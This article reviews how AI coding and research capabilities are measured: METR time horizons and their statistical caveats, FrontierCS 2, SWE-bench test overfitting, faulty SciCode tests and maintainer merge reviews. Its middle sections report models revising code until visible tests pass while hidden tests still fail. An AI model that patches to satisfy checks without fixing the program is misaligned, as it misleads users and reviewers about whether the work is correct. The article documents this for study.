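These two studies limit working time. METR also uses time to measure a task's difficulty, based on how long the task takes people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a 10-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person 10 hours.

Kwa and colleagues calculate it as follows:

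1. They collect tasks of very different lengths. In one that takes a few seconds, the person picks the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take around 30 hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of *n* times multiplied together. If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
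4. A statistical fit finds the curve that best relates the model's success rate to task length.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

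Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its *β* was close to 1. The formula therefore predicts that the model would complete about one in five tasks that take people four hours.

People never finish RE-Bench's tasks and can only improve their score, so Kwa and colleagues set each task's length at eight hours. A model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

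In the original study, the horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. It grew partly because models got better at recovering from mistakes. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. The same fault kept GPT-4 stuck on the `monitors` task.

Doubling the time horizon is a larger step at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

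Estimates also become less certain as models approach the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few very long tasks, and many of those had estimated rather than measured lengths. The estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are included. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

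### What happens when failed human attempts count

Only about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR ignores the rest when it sets a task's length. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in four, and the third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean for all three would be at least four hours.

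Leaving out failures therefore makes tasks look shorter and models less capable. A model that completes this task half the time would get credit for a 2.8-hour task instead of a four-hour one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the correction lengthened the horizons of both old and new models.

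Measurement noise has the opposite effect. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some whose human times are too high by chance. METR estimates that correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. The two corrections could roughly cancel out, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

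The success filter also makes the comparison uneven, because a 50% horizon counts every failure by the model, while the human times come only from people who succeeded. People fail long tasks too, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that people do better than the model on longer tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore also fits a success curve to the human participants and finds the task length at which the human and model curves cross. The fitted human success rate falls to 22% for 16-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it succeeded more often than METR's participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. Model horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

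The crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes of the curves. Setting the two success rates equal gives

log *t*\* = (*β*ₘ log *h*ₘ − *β*ₚ log *h*ₚ) / (*β*ₘ − *β*ₚ)

where *t*\* is the task length at which they cross, and the subscripts *m* and *p* stand for the model and people. If the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and *t*\* can become enormous. For example, suppose people have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, and a model has a horizon of three hours. With a slope of 0.8, the model stays ahead up to about 10 hours. With a slope of 0.65, it stays ahead up to about 390 hours, and with 0.61, up to more than 100 billion.

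This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses the model's crossing point and warns against taking the number literally. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. METR considers the human success rates weak because people had too little incentive to finish long tasks, although Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for success and speed. The calculation shows that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the people METR tested, but not whether it would beat people who had good reason to keep going.

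### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, models had caught up with the experts' average eight-hour score on most of RE-Bench. METR's set of time horizon tasks then included five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed between 86% and 100% of the time. The tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation tasks, so it may do better on RE-Bench than on other kinds of work.

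The experts' narrow lead at eight hours had largely disappeared, but this doesn't reverse the whole 2024 result. The 32-hour comparison used the best of four human attempts, which is a higher standard than the eight-hour average.

METR needed harder tasks to measure models of this strength. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added some in January. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, along with open-ended tasks that are harder to score. Skilled people did many of the same tasks as the models, and METR again rated each task's difficulty by how long they took.

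Models are still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, mainly where software can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Growth had already sped up before the update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, or one doubling every 3.3 months. Because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, the doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months, but even five months is shorter than the seven in the original study. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low.

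### Published code as the human bar

Testing people on such long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the people had finished, testing newer models might require even longer tasks.

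Using code that people have already written is cheaper. For *FrontierCS 2* (2026), Mang, Zheng and colleagues built 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, almost all from published papers. They took the code released with a paper, deleted the part that implemented the paper's main contribution, and left the rest in place. An agent has to write a replacement that beats the original.

Each agent gets five hours and no internet access. It can submit a patch (a set of changes to the code) at any time, and a judge returns a score on a development set of tests and the number of tests that met each requirement. The agent never sees the authors' score. At the end, it chooses one patch as its final answer. The judge grades that patch on tests that include new cases, so the agent has to decide which version will work best on cases it hasn't seen.

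To pass, the patch must beat the authors' code on every measure in every test. One task is based on a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some steps exactly and estimating others. The agent's version must take at most 96% of the authors' time and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation. It failed because image quality fell outside the limits on two clips, and no other agent passed this task either.

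Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent tried each task only once, so the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 percentage points either way.

A later leaderboard shows roughly how much the scores can change. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 20 models, with Opus 5.5 still at 28 passes and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 26. Argon had passed at most 23 in the earlier paper. Argon's provider had refused to complete two of the original runs, but that could explain only part of the difference.

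Beating published code is different from beating its authors in a contest. The authors had no five-hour limit and may have worked on their ideas for months. They also had to come up with the idea and build the system around it, whereas the agent starts with a working system that is missing one part. The agent knows that a solution exists and roughly where it belongs. It may also remember the paper from its training data, although on tasks like the video one, an exact copy of the published code would fail because it would be no faster.

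A failure also doesn't mean that the agent's code was worse overall. Most runs that beat the authors' combined score still missed at least one requirement, so the pass rate understates how often agents write code that is better overall.

FrontierCS 2 uses the authors' code as its human baseline instead of testing people live. The biggest drawback is that the code provides only one human score, with no record of how good the authors' work was after five hours or five weeks. FrontierCS 2 can show that an agent reached that score in five hours, but not whether or when people would overtake the agent.

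It can, however, show one model overtaking another as the spending limit rises. Mang and colleagues estimated each agent's ability under different spending limits, counting any run that went over the limit as unfinished. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest limits and Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its runs may have cost more than was recorded.

### Longer tasks or less feedback

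On tasks like RE-Bench's, where code calculates the score, people have lost most of the advantage they had at eight hours in 2024. OpenAI's win in the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final is further evidence of this. People may still have an advantage when the work lasts several days or weeks, but there is little evidence for this. In PaperBench, people were ahead of o1 at 48 hours, but o1 is far weaker than current models. The 16 unsolved tasks in FrontierCS 2 show that agents can't always match in five hours what researchers achieved without that limit, but it's unclear from these tasks how the agents would do with more time.

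There is better evidence that models trail people where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America describes some tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither task lets a model try something, see a number rise or fall, and try again. Developers face a similar problem with reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

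Long projects often combine both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled all the engineering for two machine learning papers. But both papers ran onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS, the conference they were written for, would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. One of the agents' papers had no figures in its main text, while the human researchers' paper on the same subject had 15. A page limit is easy to check, but exceeding it produces no error message, so the agents had to think of checking.

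Length and poor feedback usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kwa and colleagues tried to separate them by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points. Their tasks averaged only 3.2 of the 16 kinds, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would involve at least nine.

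Messier tasks are therefore harder for models than cleaner tasks of the same length. But messiness didn't slow the models' progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and cleaner halves.

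## What passing the tests leaves out

Models have improved fastest at work that software can check, but a passing score shows only that a program satisfied its tests. A programmer who revises code until the visible tests pass can raise the score without improving the program, and a correct program can fail a faulty test.

### A revision that fits one test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's administration pages displayed some stored data in Python's notation, with single quotes, instead of in JSON, a common data format that uses double quotes. A model had to correct this. A model had also written the visible test, which checked that one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`, appeared with double quotes.

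The model's first patch failed. Its revision called `json.dumps`, which converts a value to JSON, and displayed a placeholder for an empty field if the conversion failed. This passed the visible test. The hidden test, from Django's developers, tried four other values:

| Stored value | Correct display | Revised program displays |
|---|---|---|
| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | the same |
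| `['a', 'b']` | `["a", "b"]` | the same |
| `'a'` | `"a"` | the same |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | the placeholder |

The last value can't be written as JSON because its key is a pair. Django should show it unchanged, but the revised program would make the field look empty. The only test had passed, so nothing triggered another revision.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often patches that pass the visible tests fail hidden ones, using 449 issues from real projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed the visible tests on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches (22%) failed the hidden tests. The model then revised the other 220 patches for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 passed the visible tests, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests.

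Revision added 22 tasks to the visible score but only five to the number of tasks actually solved, because one of the eight correct patches had been correct from the start and revision broke two correct patches elsewhere. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 13 of 22 repaired patches failing the hidden tests.

Fitting to the test explains only some of this, because tasks that need revision are also harder and some of the visible tests were probably wrong. When Claude was shown only a pass or fail and not the test itself, 13 of the 18 patches that passed were still wrong. A model that keeps changing its code until it passes can end up fitting a test it has never read.

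### Mistakes that no visible test catches

The gap between visible and hidden scores can be much larger in big programs. In *SpecBench (2026)*, the gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points in programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, size alone was a weak predictor of the gap, and more capable models had smaller gaps.

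A model that revises its code only when a visible test fails won't fix faults that those tests miss. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. One program for checking web addresses failed on addresses with a user name before the site's name, a trick that can make a hostile address look trustworthy. In one set of 55 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first programs all passed the visible tests, so the model was never asked to revise them, although five failed the hidden tests.

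An agent can write more tests of its own, but it may overlook the same cases in its tests as in its code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each on a single Python project. The agents could run anything before submitting, but never saw the hidden tests or their results. They tended to submit once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with all hidden tests passing.

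Cuadron and Gupta also compared agents' code with people's. When all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did only one percentage point worse on average building on their own code than on the developers' code. When earlier work contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents' main weakness was therefore failing to notice their own mistakes. No people attempted the chains of requests, so it is unknown how many mistakes a programmer would have missed.

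### When the test is wrong

A faulty test can also make a capable programmer look weak. SciCode is a benchmark of research problems in mathematics and the natural sciences. Each main problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if its code passes the tests for every step. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the 65 problems used for testing. They found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause the tests to reject correct code. These affected 58 of the 64 problems that remained after the team dropped one for having no unique answer.

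One problem asked for a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors. The last step of the method only flips some signs, so the solution is correct with or without it. The test accepted only one version, and the instructions didn't specify which. Unstated conventions like this were the most common scientific defect, with 77 cases. Another 33 defects were wrong reference answers.

Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions. These are the shares of main problems that five of them solved:

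| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Across all 12 models, the range rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth.

The rise is so large partly because one rejected step fails the whole problem. A main problem averages about 4.5 steps. If the steps are independent, a model that passes 55% of them solves about 7% of problems (0.55^4.5), and a model that passes 92% solves about 69%.

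The corrected instructions contain more information, which might have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a problem needed to have a definite answer, and they made eight lenient tests stricter. In both versions, the models also had background notes written by experts. GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the corrected main problems with the notes and 65.6% without them.

Hu and colleagues tested only models, but the same defects could distort a comparison with people. Suppose a person and a model can each solve 90 of 100 problems, but the tests for 30 of those 90 require an unstated convention that neither would guess. A model with one attempt passes 60. A person who sees the expected answers after a failure can adopt the conventions and pass all 90, a 30-point gap that comes entirely from the tests. If the model could also see the expected answers, the gap might disappear,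 but both would seem to gain 30 points from debugging. The missing "acc" label in the `monitors` task had the same effect on a smaller scale.

Benchmarks built from real software projects have this problem too. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed code change) to check that particular change. Such tests can reject other valid solutions.

### What maintainers would merge

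Even a good test checks only how a program behaves. A project's maintainers also decide whether they want to keep the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told who had written any of the patches.

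Depending on the model, the maintainers would have merged about a third to a half of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. Because they rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had already accepted, METR treats 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, so a merge rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

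The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 patches, so a 34% merge rate could become anything from 42% to 62% after the adjustment.

Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch. All the rejected patches had passed the tests, but some didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

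A model's time horizon also depends on how its work is judged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

The review conditions weren't quite normal. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which helped the models. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had compared test results with code review on 18 larger tasks, but METR's own staff reviewed the code.

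### The missing round of review

In METR's study, models submitted each patch once, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. The human patches used for comparison were the final versions that projects had merged, which people may have revised several times. METR gives this difference as a reason not to treat the results as a limit on what models can do.

METR's other ratings suggest that a light revision might have been enough for about a third of the patches that passed the tests but that maintainers wouldn't merge. On average, the models produced such patches for about 35% of the tasks. This figure falls to 24% if METR accepts any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The other rejected patches needed more work, but the models might still have managed it with a reviewer's comments.

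Reviewers can tell a programmer things that a test run can't, such as that a correct function duplicates one the project already has. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests. Besides mistakes in behaviour, reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security.

Agents can sometimes use such comments. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged agents' work when the agents responded to specific requests and moved towards what the reviewers wanted. But reviewers may also spend more time on pull requests that already look promising. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that discussions between reviewers took 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The AI-written code may have had more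 problems, or it may just have been harder to understand.

Cuadron and Gupta tested much simpler outside feedback. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although in another 3% to 9% of chains the agent broke something that had worked. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one of these messages and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as sending the bare message three times. These messages came from hidden tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents respond to criticism of their design.

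Many pull requests get no visible review, whether an agent or a person wrote them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that people left a recorded review on 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones in the same projects. Maintainers may read code without commenting, but the first version of many contributions has to be good enough.

### FrontierCode and mergeable code

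*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch gets zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require for merging. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and how important they are.

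One task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

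Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. When the benchmark launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A mergeable patch can still lose points for style, so the share of a model's patches that met every essential criterion must be at least as high as its score.

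FrontierCode lets a model revise its code before submitting it, but not after review. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an agent working alone in a container, an isolated copy of the project and its software. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times, without giving it comments between runs, and averaged the results. Cognition published scores only for models, so readers can't use them to measure how far the best models are from a human contributor.

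Human programmers wouldn't necessarily score 100% on FrontierCode 2.0. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found cases that the original code handled badly. Some human code that passed review might therefore fail the benchmark. For a useful human baseline, experienced contributors would attempt the same tasks, and the same maintainer would give both the contributors and the models a round of comments.

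### Where tests are enough

Well-checked hidden tests can show, without a reviewer, whether people or models more often write programs that give correct results, and how much each improves by revising. Visible tests are weaker evidence because the programmer has been working to pass them. Tests also can't establish that code will be easy to maintain, that it fits the project, or that the tests check for the right behavior. People who know the project or the subject have to judge those things.

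Human reviewers can misjudge whether a change makes a program faster, so its speed has to be measured, however convincing the code looks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to speed up programs and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or slowed the program on its main workload. Nearly half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

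Review by another model isn't yet a good substitute for human review. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it correct, and they were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. FrontierCode also uses a model to grade style and design, but that model applies specific criteria from a maintainer, which is easier than deciding without help whether a program is correct.

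People who read the code can also recognise a good idea that the score doesn't reflect. In one FrontierCS 2 task, agents had to improve a system that looks up database entries without revealing to the server which entry the user wants. Muse Wonder 1.0 used a technique from disk storage to make each reply much smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol cut far less data but got a slightly higher score. Mang and colleagues discovered the better idea only when they read the code.
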